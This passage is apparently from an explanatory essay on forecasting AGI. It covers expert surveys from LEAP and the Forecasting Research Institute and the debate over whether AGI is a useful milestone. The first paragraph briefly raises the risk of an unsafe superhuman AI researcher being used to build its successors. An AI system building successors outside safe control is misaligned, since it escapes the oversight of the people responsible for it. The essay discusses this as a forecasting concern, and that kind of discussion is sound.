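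The argument for acting early is even stronger for AI that does AI research. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that using an unsafe one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Such a system might know nothing about music and never have a new idea about gravity. If they are right, the most dangerous period would begin before it passed the Einstein test. Their dates could easily be too early, but safeguards take time to build, so even a modest chance that they are right is a reason to start building them before anyone agrees that AGI exists.

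The LEAP experts also expect enormous effects before AGI. On average, they gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would be at least as important as electricity by 2040, but their median answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts think such an event is more likely than AGI by 2050.

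### Should forecasters drop AGI?

Some people conclude that AGI isn't a useful milestone. Information Age reports that Sam Altman has called it an "irrelevant marketing term", though his company has spent years promising to build it. Siegler also sees it as marketing, and notes that nothing changed overnight when Brockman declared the AGI era. If AI improves gradually and unevenly, it may not become general on any particular day, and a forecast of when it will do so will mostly reflect how the forecaster defines AGI.

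More specific questions avoid this problem. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains that LEAP's organisers wanted to replace vague claims about AGI with predictions people could check, such as when self-driving cars will make 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips. A city can use that forecast for planning without deciding whether the cars are intelligent.

But a long list of specific forecasts doesn't show whether AI is becoming able to do almost everything, which many people want to know when they choose a career or write a law. The Riemann forecasts were very specific, yet people still argued after a proof about what else the same systems could do. LEAP's organisers eventually asked about AGI too, and they described it in two different ways despite defining it carefully.
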